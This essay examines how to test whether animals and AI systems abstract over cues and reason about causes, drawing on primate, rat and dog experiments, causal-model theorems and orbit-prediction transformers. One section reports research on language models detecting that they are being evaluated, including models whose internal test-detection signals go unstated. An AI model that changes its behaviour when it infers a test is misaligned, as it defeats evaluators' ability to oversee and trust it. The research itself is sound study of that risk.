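In 1996, the psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed testing for an intervening variable, an internal state that connects many different signs to many different responses. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* calls this the closest thing to a proposal that both sides could accept. The first criterion applies the same idea to forecasting in general. A forecaster abstracts over a set of cues to the extent that they affect its responses through one shared internal variable.

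Suppose a chimpanzee knows six signs that a rival is watching, such as a raised head or a gap between two rocks, and has five responses, such as leaving food alone or hiding what it holds. If it learns each pairing of sign and response separately, it needs 6 × 5 = 30 links. If every sign feeds one internal state that controls every response, it needs 6 + 5 = 11 links.

Connecting n signs directly to m responses takes n × m links, while connecting them through a shared state takes n + m. With six signs and one response, that means six direct links or seven through the state, so the shared state saves nothing. With six signs and two responses, it means 12 direct links or eight through the state. Experiments that measure only one response therefore give no reason to prefer the shared state, however many signs they use.

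Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing causal chains with causal forks. In a chain, a stimulus leads to one or more internal states and then to a single response. Data on how often the response follows the stimulus cannot show how many states lie between them. In a fork, one internal state leads to two responses and can affect how often they occur together.

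Sober based a test on two experiments by Alicia Melis and colleagues in which chimpanzees could steal food from a competitor. In one, they could reach through an opaque or a transparent tunnel, and in the other, through a quiet or a noisy trapdoor. They mostly chose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor. Sober proposed giving each chimpanzee both choices in quick succession. If one thought guides both choices, such as that the competitor might notice, then a chimpanzee that chooses the opaque tunnel should be more likely to choose the quiet trapdoor. If two unrelated habits guide them, the choices should be independent given the stimuli.

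The expected effect could be small. Suppose a chimpanzee has the thought on 60% of occasions. It chooses correctly 90% of the time when it has the thought and 50% of the time when it doesn't. It would get each choice right on 74% of occasions and both right on 58.6%, compared with 54.8% if the choices were independent. An experimenter would need about 200 pairs of choices for a good chance of detecting that difference. The choices would also be correlated if the chimpanzee were just more alert on some occasions.

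Andrews's deeper objection is that a behaviour-reader could also connect the two tasks. It might have learned that it gets food when the competitor does not detect it, and have grouped hiding behind rocks with keeping quiet. "Detection" in this sense need not be mental, since litmus paper detects acid. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck also argues that Sober's reply to the logical problem fails, according to a summary on The Brains Blog. But she finds a better reply in the parsimony of the chimpanzee's own model of behaviour, rather than that of the scientist's model of the chimpanzee.

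Having fewer links could help the animal because each link can draw on more encounters. Suppose it learns from 300 encounters, spread evenly over the 30 combinations of sign and response. Each direct link then rests on ten encounters. With a shared state, each sign's link can draw on 50 encounters and each response's link on 60, so chance events in any one encounter matter less. This advantage depends on the signs indicating the same thing. If one sign mattered for only one response, pooling would mistakenly spread its influence to the other four.

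### Teaching a new sign

Adding a seventh sign is the easiest way to test which arrangement the chimpanzee uses. If the signs share one hidden state, it needs to learn only one new link, from the sign to the state, and all five responses should follow. If each sign is linked separately to each response, it needs to learn five new links, so teaching it to leave food alone when the new sign appears should not affect whether it hides what it is holding.

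The prediction can also be numerical. Let p be the probability of the hidden state that the animal infers from a sign. Let a be how often it makes a given response when it is sure the state is present, and b how often when it is sure the state is absent. If the response rises in proportion to p, then

response rate = b + p(a − b).

Suppose the chimpanzee leaves food alone 90% of the time when it is sure that a rival is watching and 10% of the time when it is sure that none is. After training with the new sign, it leaves food alone 70% of the time when the sign appears, so p, the probability it assigns to a rival watching, is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75. Suppose it also hides food it is holding 60% of the time when it is sure that a rival is watching and 20% of the time when it is sure that none is. The first time the new sign appears while it is holding food, the probability that it hides the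 food should be 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, although nobody has taught it to hide food in response to that sign.

A large set of separate rules could still match these results if the animal already has a rule for the new sign, or for something that looks like it. This is especially likely with a system that has learned from enormous amounts of data. Such a system may also have room for millions of separate links, so the saving from 30 links to 11 is no evidence that it uses a shared state.

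Teaching the new sign by pairing it with an old one can create another problem. If a tone sounds whenever the rival raises its head, for example, the animal may link the tone to the raised head and then use the old sign's five links. This also takes only one new link. To test for it, the experimenter could make the raised head uninformative, perhaps with a rival that never takes food. If the tone works through the raised head, it should lose its effect too.

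A third possibility is that the sign makes the animal afraid, and fear produces all five responses. Fear would be an intervening variable, but it would represent the animal's own condition rather than whether anyone is watching. Experimenters can test for this by including responses that should change in opposite directions. A chimpanzee should avoid stealing from someone who can see it but prefer to beg from that person. Fear alone would not increase begging.

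### What the shared state represents

An animal that passes such a test groups the signs together, but it may not group them as signs of seeing. Penn and Povinelli accepted in 2007 that grouping visibly different patterns of behaviour by the mental state behind them would be real evidence of mind-reading. Lurz asks for more evidence, because a chimpanzee might perceive all the different situations as cases of one relation, line of gaze.

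Lurz designed an experiment to rule this out. Two chimpanzees, one dominant and one subordinate, first learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake, and the subordinate learns that the dominant takes only the real ones. Then the subordinate alone learns, using objects other than bananas, that a red transparent barrier makes yellow things look orange. In the test, a yellow banana lies behind the red barrier. The dominant has a line of gaze to the banana, so a subordinate that tracks only line of gaze should leave it alone, but one that understands how things look to others should take it, because the dominant will think it is fake.

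Buckner applies Lurz's method for building rival explanations to Lurz's own experiment. The subordinate might class "a yellow object behind a red barrier" with "an orange object in the open", because the two situations seem to offer the same opportunities for action. It would then expect the dominant to ignore the banana, without any idea of how things look to others. This explanation makes the same prediction as Lurz's and also requires the animal to group visibly different situations together, so the two differ only in the content of that abstraction.

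Buckner determines what a representation represents by looking at how it changes through learning, an approach he adapts from the philosopher Fred Dretske. If an animal drops signs that mislead it, takes up new ones that indicate seeing, and combines these with the old ones, then its learning is converging on seeing. The animal doesn't need an unlimited set of signs or perfect performance. Buckner suggests testing whether chimpanzees can learn that a blind rival's line of gaze is harmless.

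He also proposes an enclosure in which the subordinate can see the barriers from one position and the food from another, but never both at once. The subordinate would have to combine the two views to know which food is safe, so it could not simply perceive the line of gaze.

Buckner also argues from the animal's needs. A subordinate avoids certain food because it does not want the beating it would get if the dominant saw it take the food. The dominant's line of gaze matters to the subordinate only as a sign of whether the dominant will see this. The argument doesn't always favour the richer interpretation. Chimpanzees choose stone hammers that suit the nuts they want to crack, which may show that they represent weight, but Povinelli suggests that they represent only the effort of lifting. Effort matters to the animal in its own right, so the simpler interpretation is plausible here.

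The remaining dispute is less important for a test of forecasting. An animal that infers from different cues that "the rival has unobstructed access to the food" has abstracted over those cues, whether or not it thinks of that access as mental. The distinction matters when it changes the forecast, as it would for a blind rival whose eyes are open.

### Heyes's goggles

Teaching a new sign by letting the animal watch others react to it would also teach it a behavioural rule. In 1998, Heyes proposed using the animal's own experience instead. She started from a method in which an animal first learns to tell two states apart using one pair of signs, and the experimenter then changes the signs. In an experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, chimpanzees learned to take advice about hidden food from the trainer who had hidden it and not from one who had been out of the room. Later both trainers stayed,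 but one had a bag over his head. The chimpanzees received rewards in this second stage, so they might have learned a new rule about bags.

Heyes's version has three stages.

1. Chimpanzees wear two pairs of goggles with differently coloured rims, say red and blue. One pair is opaque and the other lets them see. Half the animals get opaque red goggles and half opaque blue ones, and none of them ever sees anyone else wearing goggles.
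2. They learn to choose the container indicated by a trainer who watched the food go in, and to ignore a trainer who was out of the room.
3. In occasional test trials, both trainers stay, and each wears one of the two pairs while a third person hides the food. The animals get no consistent reward for following either trainer.

In the last stage, the trainers differ visibly only in the colour of their goggles' rims. An animal that prefers the trainer in see-through goggles must be using what it learned while wearing them. To make sure that only the rims distinguish the two kinds of goggles, Heyes would first try to train other chimpanzees to tell them apart when the rims are the same colour, which should be impossible.

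Andrews argues that behaviour-reading could explain success even on this test. A chimpanzee in opaque goggles may learn that it cannot do things while wearing them, and so expect the same of others who wear them. Penn and Povinelli reply that bumping into objects is a specific physical effect. To infer that a person in opaque goggles will not respond to begging, they argue, the chimpanzee must grasp a general condition, being unable to see what is going on, and apply it to someone else. Their reply supports the claim that success would require abstraction, because the chimpanzee would have to apply what it learned in one activity to another.

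### What apes and dogs did

Several groups have tried versions of this idea. In an early attempt, Penn and Povinelli gave chimpanzees experience with buckets that had opaque or see-through visors, but the chimpanzees did not use this experience when begging. In a study by Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks, 18-month-old infants did better. The infants followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more often if they had worn a trick blindfold they could see through.

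Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, adapted the infant study for 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, using masks that looked like large hand mirrors. For eight minutes, an experimenter held a mask between the chimpanzee's eyes and various toys and pieces of fruit, so that the chimpanzee learned whether it could see through the mask. She then held a mask in front of her own face and turned towards one of two toys. The chimpanzees looked at the correct side in about 60% of trials and the wrong side in about 33%, whether or not they had been able to see through the mask they experienced.

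Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow gaze too automatically for the task to reveal what they understand. But in an earlier experiment involving two of the same researchers, chimpanzees followed a person's gaze in about 60% of trials when the person looked through a window and 30% when an opaque barrier stood in the way, so their gaze-following can take some account of barriers. Karg and colleagues' explanation also shows that supporters of the mind-reading hypothesis do not always count a negative result against it, which weakens Halina's contrast between the two sides.

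In the second experiment, eighteen chimpanzees could steal food from one of two boxes while a human competitor sat opposite. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a screen as its lid. The chimpanzees had been able to see through the screen when the lid was open, but it looked opaque to them once the lid was closed. The competitor could still see through it. The chimpanzees preferred to steal from the box with the truly opaque lid, so their own experience with the screen affected their choice here, although it had not affected their gaze-following.

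In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues measured where apes looked instead of giving them a choice. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape spent about five minutes with a white cloth barrier while an experimenter moved food and objects behind it. The cloth was see-through from close up for 24 apes and opaque for the other 23, but the two barriers looked the same from a distance.

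The next day, both groups of apes had a short reminder of the barrier and then watched the same video. In it, a character dressed as an ape hid an object in one of two boxes while a man watched. After the man went behind the barrier, the character moved the object to the other box, then took it out and left with it. The man came back and reached towards the space between the boxes for six seconds. He should expect the object to be in the first box if he could not see through the barrier, and know that it was gone if he could. The design built on *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), in which three species of great ape looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object to be.

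Kano and colleagues scored each ape by subtracting its looking time at the second box from its looking time at the first, then dividing by the total. Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier looked more towards the first box than those that had experienced the see-through one (p = 0.033). The opaque-barrier group's scores were above chance (p = 0.019), but the see-through group's were not (p = 0.42).

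The evidence is fairly weak, though. The scores came from only 30 of the 47 apes, 13 with the opaque barrier and 17 with the see-through one. The researchers also recorded which box each ape looked at first, and found no reliable difference between the groups (p = 0.46). With two measures, a common correction lowers the threshold for a reliable result from 0.05 to 0.025, and the p-value for the scores, 0.033, is above that. However, recent studies of this kind have relied mainly on looking time because it gives more consistent results.

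They also answered objections Heyes had made to a similar study with infants. One was that infants who had worn a trick blindfold might have been less distracted by the blindfold in the video and so more likely to notice the toy being removed. But the groups of apes did not differ in their attention to the barrier or to the object's movements.

If the effect is real, the apes used what they had learned from looking at food behind a cloth in a response they had never made in connection with that cloth. A separate rule about how people behave near such barriers cannot explain this, because the apes had never seen anyone use one. But an ape could still pass by tracking line of gaze, if it had learned that this cloth blocks it. The result also covers only one new sign and one response, which is less than the five-response test would require.

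Dogs gave a clearer negative result. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) tested 92 pet dogs with a blue tunnel and a yellow tunnel. One tunnel had a transparent screen inside and the other had an opaque one, but the dogs could not see the screens from where they started. In the first experiment, the researchers checked whether the dogs had learned which tunnel was which. An experimenter sat out of sight behind the tunnels making chopping sounds, and 23 of the 32 dogs in the main analysis went first to the tunnel that would let them see her.

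The same dogs did not follow her gaze more often when she looked through the transparent screen. In the second experiment, dogs did not prefer to steal first from the place the opaque screen hid from her. They had learned what the colours indicated and used this to see for themselves, but it had no detectable effect on what they expected of a person. If the researchers had not checked that the dogs knew the colours, they could not have ruled out a failure to learn them.

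An animal can also use its own reactions as a cue to what others will do. In *Differing views*, chimpanzees chose between two sticks of the same size, one of which looked longer from a competitor's side. They avoided that stick more often when the competitor had chosen first, as if they knew how it looked to the competitor. But they also preferred that stick themselves, and when the experimenters changed the setup to remove this preference, the effect disappeared. Six-year-old children passed the test without having this preference. The chimpanzees may therefore have used their own preference to predict the competitor's choice, which works only when both prefer the same thing.

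### Inferring a test or recognising its format

Evaluators of language models face a similar problem, because a model that can detect that it is being evaluated may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested. Being under evaluation is a hidden state that a model could infer from many signs, including the purpose of a request and the consequences of the answer. A model could also react to a format common in tests, such as a question with options labelled A to D.

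Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied which of these cues small models rely on. They gave six models texts from tests and from real use, and asked them to decide where each text came from and explain their reasoning step by step. A larger language model then sorted the explanations by their main reason into four categories: "task formatting", such as multiple-choice options; "synthetic inputs", or details that look invented, such as a city called Exampleville; recognising a particular published test; and reasoning about why someone would make the request.

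| Model | Formatting and synthetic inputs | Recognising a known test | Reasoning about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 69.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

The sorting model could not classify the remaining explanations. In the three models with fewer than 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), formatting and synthetic inputs accounted for at least 90% of the stated reasons. In the two largest models, they accounted for 60% to 66%.

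Singh and Chaudhary describe the change as a move from format to context, but nearly half of the growth in the other two categories came from recognising known tests. A model that recognises a published mathematics problem has matched one more cue, which would not help it on a new test. Reasoning about purpose is closer to inferring a hidden state, but it made up less than a fifth of the stated reasons even in the two largest models.

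The researchers also used integrated gradients to look for the words that influenced two of the models. This method compares a text with a blank input and divides the difference in the model's answer among the text's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal. The signal was more spread out in the larger Phi-3 Medium, where the top 5% carried about 45%, but that is still nine times what they would carry if every token counted equally.

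A spread-out signal is consistent with a model that uses the whole context, but also with one that adds up many small cues without connecting them. The 300 texts in this analysis were also designed around only two kinds of cue, formatting and synthetic inputs. In one pair, the test version asked for the probability of drawing a heart from a pack of cards and listed four answers, while the real-use version had someone checking the same calculation for a tutoring app. Such texts can show how strongly a model reacts to format, but not how well it would infer that a text is a test when the format doesn't indicate it.

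All six models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the results may not apply to those. The task was also to identify where a text came from, which is not quite the same as detecting that one is being tested. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the models' explanations may not reflect how they reached their answers. The sorting model's 93% agreement with human annotators shows only that it usually classified those explanations as people would.

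Heidari and colleagues compared models' statements with their internal activity. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. At each model's best layer, this pattern ranked a random test prompt and a random ordinary prompt in the correct order more than 70% of the time. But on 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's responses expressed no suspicion of a test. The correlation between the internal signal and stated suspicion never exceeded 0.19 in either direction.

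This correlation is low partly because the models' responses rarely mentioned any suspicion of being tested. In the model with the highest share of such responses, they made up only 6.1% of the total, so even perfect agreement would give a rank correlation of only about 0.41. In the model with the lowest share, 0.17%, the maximum would be about 0.07. Even so, in four of the six models the internal signal predicted these statements no better than a randomly chosen pattern of activity did. The absence of such statements is therefore poor evidence that a model has not detected the signs of a test.

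Teaching a model a new sign would test abstraction more directly, but neither study did this. Researchers could train a model to label texts containing a previously meaningless file name as tests, then put the file name into other tasks. If the model became more cautious in the same ways as it does with familiar signs of a test, that would suggest a shared internal state. If it only applied the label, it would have learned just a link between the file name and the label.

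## Second criterion: changing the forecast when the causes change

A forecaster that abstracts over cues may still be wrong about the weather after someone tampers with the barometer. The second criterion is sensitivity to changed causes, meaning how accurately a forecaster adjusts its forecast when it sees or hears that the causes of events have changed. It must adjust before it experiences any outcomes after the change, because an association would also adjust after enough storms and calm days.

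The forecast should also stay the same when a change is irrelevant to it. If a child polishes the barometer's glass, the needle still follows the pressure, so the forecast after a low reading should remain 0.659. Going back to the base rate is right when someone has pushed the needle, but a forecaster that did so after every disturbance would get the polished glass wrong.

### Observing a low reading and making one

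On an ordinary day, the probability of a storm after a low reading is P(storm | low), where the bar means "given that we observe". If a child has pushed the needle down, the probability is P(storm | do(low)), where do(low) means that someone has set the needle to "low" from outside. The first is 0.659 and the second is 0.3.

A causal model gives both numbers. In the harbour, the pressure p affects the reading and the storm separately, so the probability of any combination of the three is

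P(p, reading, storm) = P(p) · P(reading | p) · P(storm | p).

The push removes the middle factor, because the pressure no longer determines the reading, and leaves the other two as they were. This gives

P(storm | low) = Σ P(p | low) · P(storm | p) = 0.659

P(storm | do(low)) = Σ P(p) · P(storm | p) = 0.3.

Both lines average the chance of a storm over the possible pressures. The first line gives more weight to the pressures that usually go with a low reading, while the second weights each pressure by how often it occurs overall.

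Records of undisturbed days cannot show which of these numbers applies after someone pushes the needle. The harbour's table of 1,000 days fits equally well whether pressure causes both the reading and the storm, low readings cause storms, or storms move the needle. All three models can give the same probability to every record of undisturbed days, so a longer record would not help us choose between them. Yet if low readings caused storms, pushing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 0.659. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes the same point about image classifiers and similar systems. Enough training data can show how often each feature occurs with each label, but in general it cannot show whether the labels cause the features or the reverse.

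A forecaster therefore needs information beyond these records, such as how barometers work or what happened on a few days when someone moved the needle. If storms followed only about 30% of the low readings produced by moving the needle, that would be strong evidence against the model in which low readings cause storms.

### Rats that sounded their own tone

In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats distinguish a signal they observe from one they produce. They first trained rats with a light followed by a tone, then with the same light followed by food. They assumed the rats would come to represent the light as a cause of both, so that the tone would be related to food as the barometer reading is to a storm.

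In the test, the rats found a lever in the chamber for the first time. For one group, pressing it sounded the tone. Each rat in the other group, regardless of its own actions, heard the tone when a partner in the first group pressed the lever. During the tone, rats that had sounded it themselves put their noses into the food trough less than rats that had only heard it. The researchers concluded that the rats reasoned with causal models, because a rat that has just made the tone has no reason to think that the light caused it.

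The experiment also had control conditions that served the same purpose as polishing the barometer's glass. In one, the tone came before the light and the light before food, so the tone could lead to food through a chain of causes. A rat that expected this chain should look for food whether or not it had sounded the tone itself. In another, the tone and the food came together. Sounding the tone did not reliably reduce nosing in either condition.

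Dwyer, Starns and Honey repeated the experiment in 2009 and also recorded lever pressing. They proposed response competition, in which a rat busy pressing the lever has less time to nose the trough. They also found that rats nosed less after sounding the tone in both control conditions, where a causal forecaster should show no such difference. Kutlu and Schmajuk gave an associative explanation in 2012. In their model, pressing the lever has an inhibitory link to food, so pressing it directly lowers the expectation of food. The model works without representing what causes the tone.

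### Searching for food and seizing it

*Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (Bowers and Timberlake, 2018) offered another explanation, based on the order in which rats perform feeding behaviours. A hungry rat searches likely places, such as a food trough, and then grabs and bites anything the size of prey, which in a test chamber can be the lever. If each press sounds the tone, the tone always begins when the rat has just turned from searching to grabbing, whereas its partner may be doing anything at that moment.

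They tested this with 20 rats, using the original training with the light, and recorded behaviour continuously instead of only from the start of the tone. Again, rats that sounded the tone nosed the trough less during it than their partners did (p = 0.003). In the ten seconds before the tone, however, they had nosed the trough more than their partners (p = 0.003). During the tone, they also spent more time than their partners in contact with the lever and at least as much time at the far end of the chamber.

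These results are a problem for the other explanations. A rat that expected less food should also have been less active in its other feeding behaviours, but it was not. If pressing the lever kept a rat from the trough a few inches away, it should also have kept the rat from the far wall. The partners sometimes touched the lever too, and their nosing also rose beforehand and dropped around the moment of contact. Their touches produced no tone, so discounting a self-made tone cannot explain this drop.

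For the rats that sounded the tone, a model of the feeding sequence fitted nosing better than models of reduced expectation or response competition did. It scored 10.5 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, compared with 15.9 to 23.1 for the others (lower is better). However, Bowers and Timberlake wrote all the models themselves. They also did not run the control conditions, so their data cannot show whether the effect occurs only when the light comes first.

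They also found a flaw in the original reasoning. The rats could see that no light came on during the test, so a rat that believed the light caused both the tone and the food should have expected no food after either kind of tone. The original prediction makes more sense if the rats represented some unseen cause of the light, the tone and the food.

Some evidence is harder to explain by response competition. In *The effect of temporal information among events on Bayesian causal inference*, Sawa and Kurihara (2014) let two groups of 12 rats sound a signal with a lever. One group had learned the events in succession, as in the original experiment. The other had experienced each pair of events at the same time, which gave no indication that one caused the other. The group that had learned the events in succession nosed the trough less than the other group during the signal it produced. When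 a further 16 rats heard the signal regardless of what they did, the kind of training made no difference to how much they nosed the trough.

Both of the first two groups had pressed the lever, so pressing alone cannot explain why they differed. The group trained in succession pressed about twice as often (14.1 times on average, compared with 6.8), but within that group, the rats that pressed more tended, if anything, to nose the trough more.

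Other laboratories have since replicated the basic effect, and the dispute is about whether a rat expects less food when it made the tone itself. Bowers and Timberlake conclude only that this experiment is weak evidence for causal reasoning in rats, not that rats are incapable of it. The question is hard to settle because the lever changes both the cause of the tone and what the rat is doing when the tone begins. In a better test, closer to the case of the child and the barometer, all the rats would watch something else sound the tone, so none would have just grabbed a lever. The experimenters would also record several kinds of feeding behaviour.

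### Recovering a causal model from choices

Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must have learned if it continues to make good decisions after its environment changes. A distributional shift is a difference between the probabilities an agent trained on and those it now faces. Their theorem covers shifts caused by interventions, such as setting a variable to a fixed value or moving it by a fixed amount.

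Regret is the difference between the expected result of the best possible policy and that of the agent's policy. A regret bound is an upper limit, δ, on that difference. An agent with a bound of zero chooses as well as possible given its observations.

The theorem relies on these main assumptions:

- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- Its decision does not influence the events that determine how well it does. A skipper's choice to sail, for example, does not affect the weather.
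- The best decision depends on the environment, so no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent stays within its regret bound after interventions on any of the relevant variables, including hidden ones, and after any random mixture of such interventions.

Under these conditions, an outsider can work out an approximate causal model from the agent's choices alone, in almost all environments. The outsider does this by varying the mixture of interventions and noting where the agent's decision changes. If the regret is zero, the model is exact for every variable that influences the result.

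The harbour's skipper can illustrate this, with the same costs as before (40 for a day in port, 100 for a storm at sea) and so the same threshold of 0.4 for staying in port. Suppose that the needle reads low, and the skipper hears that there is a probability q that a child set it there and otherwise nobody touched it. The correct storm probability is

(0.27 + 0.03q) / (0.41 + 0.59q).

This probability is 0.659 when q is 0 and falls to 0.3 when q is 1. It drops to 0.4 when q is about 0.51, so a skipper with the right causal model stays in port when q is lower than that and sails when q is higher. If low readings caused storms, the probability would be 0.659 whatever q was, and the skipper should never sail.

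An outsider who knows the costs and the harbour's records can therefore learn about the skipper's causal model by asking what the skipper would do at different values of q. If the decision changes at q = 0.51, the two choices are equally costly there only if P(storm | do(low)) is 0.3.

A skipper who is only roughly competent reveals less. If the regret bound is 5 per day, the skipper could switch at any storm probability between 0.35 and 0.45, since the worse choice would cost at most 5 more than the better one. If the switch comes at q = 0.51, the outsider can conclude only that P(storm | do(low)) is between 0.23 and 0.37. With a bound of 10, the skipper might stay in port even after certainly seeing the push, at a cost of 40 instead of an expected 30. The outsider could not then tell from the choices that the push mattered. In the theorem, too, the possible error in the recovered model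 grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the outsider may miss weak causal relations entirely.

The skipper's example involves one intervention, whereas the full theorem requires good decisions under interventions on everything upstream of the result. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains that an agent can cope with disturbances to the direct causes of its success only if it knows how those causes work. To cope with disturbances further back, it must also know the causes of those causes, and so on.

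### What the theorem leaves open

Probably no animal or program makes good decisions after every possible intervention. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer shifts must still have learned some of the causal structure, but the theorem does not establish how much. The skipper ignores causes of the weather that lie beyond the harbour, and this might never lead to a bad decision, because no disturbance has ever occurred there.

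The theorem also places no condition on how the agent makes its decisions. The agent could look up each decision in an enormous table that listed the right choice for every shift. The table would contain the same information as a causal model, so an outsider could recover the model from it, but the agent's forecasts would not be model-based. The theorem therefore supports using changed causes to test what a forecaster knows, but it does not show that a forecaster that passes the test works through causes when it makes a forecast.

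One of the assumptions, that the agent's actions don't affect its environment, has turned out to be unnecessary. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions do affect it, such as a robot that moves through a factory and handles its products.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a follow-up theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment, where each goal consists of up to n steps in sequence. It shows that anyone can recover the probabilities of an action's results from the choices of an agent that handles such goals well. Suppose a dock robot's gripper lifts a crate with an unknown probability P. The robot can choose between two tasks, to lift at most k crates in its next 100 attempts or to lift more than k. If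 P is 0.7, a competent robot will switch from the second task to the first as k rises past about 70, so an observer can estimate P from the value of k at which the robot switches.

The error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where δ now stands for the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For P = 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.098 for goals of 50 steps and 0.0097 for goals of 5,000. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions need not have learned these probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the main result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can observe only in part.

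An agent covered by this second theorem could still fail the barometer test. Richens and colleagues note that handling new goals requires less causal knowledge than handling new environments. An agent can know how likely every next state is without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Such an agent could plan well in the undisturbed harbour and still expect a storm after a push. They also state that their theorem shows the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

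### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

A forecaster that predicts undisturbed events almost perfectly may have learned little about their causes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

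The researchers then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its star depends on their masses and the distance between them. They trained it further to predict forces, using 1% of the true values from our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which did not include distance. A simple comparison method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law all five times, so the task was feasible.

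Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller test to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 10 of the 450 force values without being told what the values represented. Most of their predictions for the other 440 were poor. Newer models might do better.

Part of the transformer's failure may come from how it received the positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, note that the coordinates had been divided into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and that the tokens for neighbouring bins started out unrelated. After training, the best linear fit recovered the true coordinates from these tokens with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents space so imprecisely would have trouble calculating distances, and therefore forces.

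Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates and varied the context length, the number of past positions the network could use. They then used linear probes to test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activity could reproduce forces or the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit.

| Context length | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
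| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given two past positions as context, the network seems to compute the force and use it to predict the next step, as Newton would have done. Given 100, it seems to fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did. The longer context gave more accurate predictions, so choosing by accuracy on ordinary orbits would favour the network that represents forces less well. However, a probe shows only that a network's activity contains a quantity, not that the network uses it.

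Liu and colleagues suggest that the force-based network would work better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. One test would be to give a planet a sudden kick. Two positions recorded after the kick show its new velocity, which is all a force-based forecast needs. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions might forecast badly for many steps, because some of those positions would come from before the kick.

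A change to the star would be a harder test. If the star suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving just fast enough to escape. A curve-fitter would keep predicting the circle. The force-based network would fail too, because it learned how force depends on distance only from orbits with the same strength of gravity, and it cannot tell from two positions that the star's mass has changed. A forecaster that represents one cause well may therefore still miss changes in another.

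Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested orbit models with changed star masses and more elongated orbits. Training some of the models to track the same planet from one moment to the next helped their predictions of the force's direction carry over to the changed systems in some comparisons. However, a better estimate of a planet's acceleration at one moment did not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable. A network can therefore represent a physical quantity without fully using it in its forecasts.

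### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, used the number of searches for certain terms to estimate how many people in the United States were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Its estimates came out earlier than the official reports of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Searches are a good cue because people who feel ill often look up their symptoms, but the number of searches also depends on factors such as news coverage and the design of the search page.

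In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) describe how the first version of Google Flu Trends matched 50 million search terms against 1,152 data points. Some terms fitted well only because they were popular in winter, such as searches about high school basketball, which the developers had to remove. Lazer and colleagues call this version "part flu detector, part winter detector". A winter detector works while flu keeps to its usual season, but the 2009 swine flu pandemic began in spring, and the system missed it.

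Google revised the system in 2009, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013, they were more than double the CDC's figures. A simple projection from the CDC's older reports had a mean absolute error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches still contained useful information.

Lazer and colleagues consider changes to Google's search engine a likely cause. In 2011 the search engine began to suggest related search terms, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses for searches about symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in illness. Like the child's push, they were outside influences on the cue. Alarming news reports may also have contributed, but Lazer and colleagues doubt that they could explain more than two years of errors.

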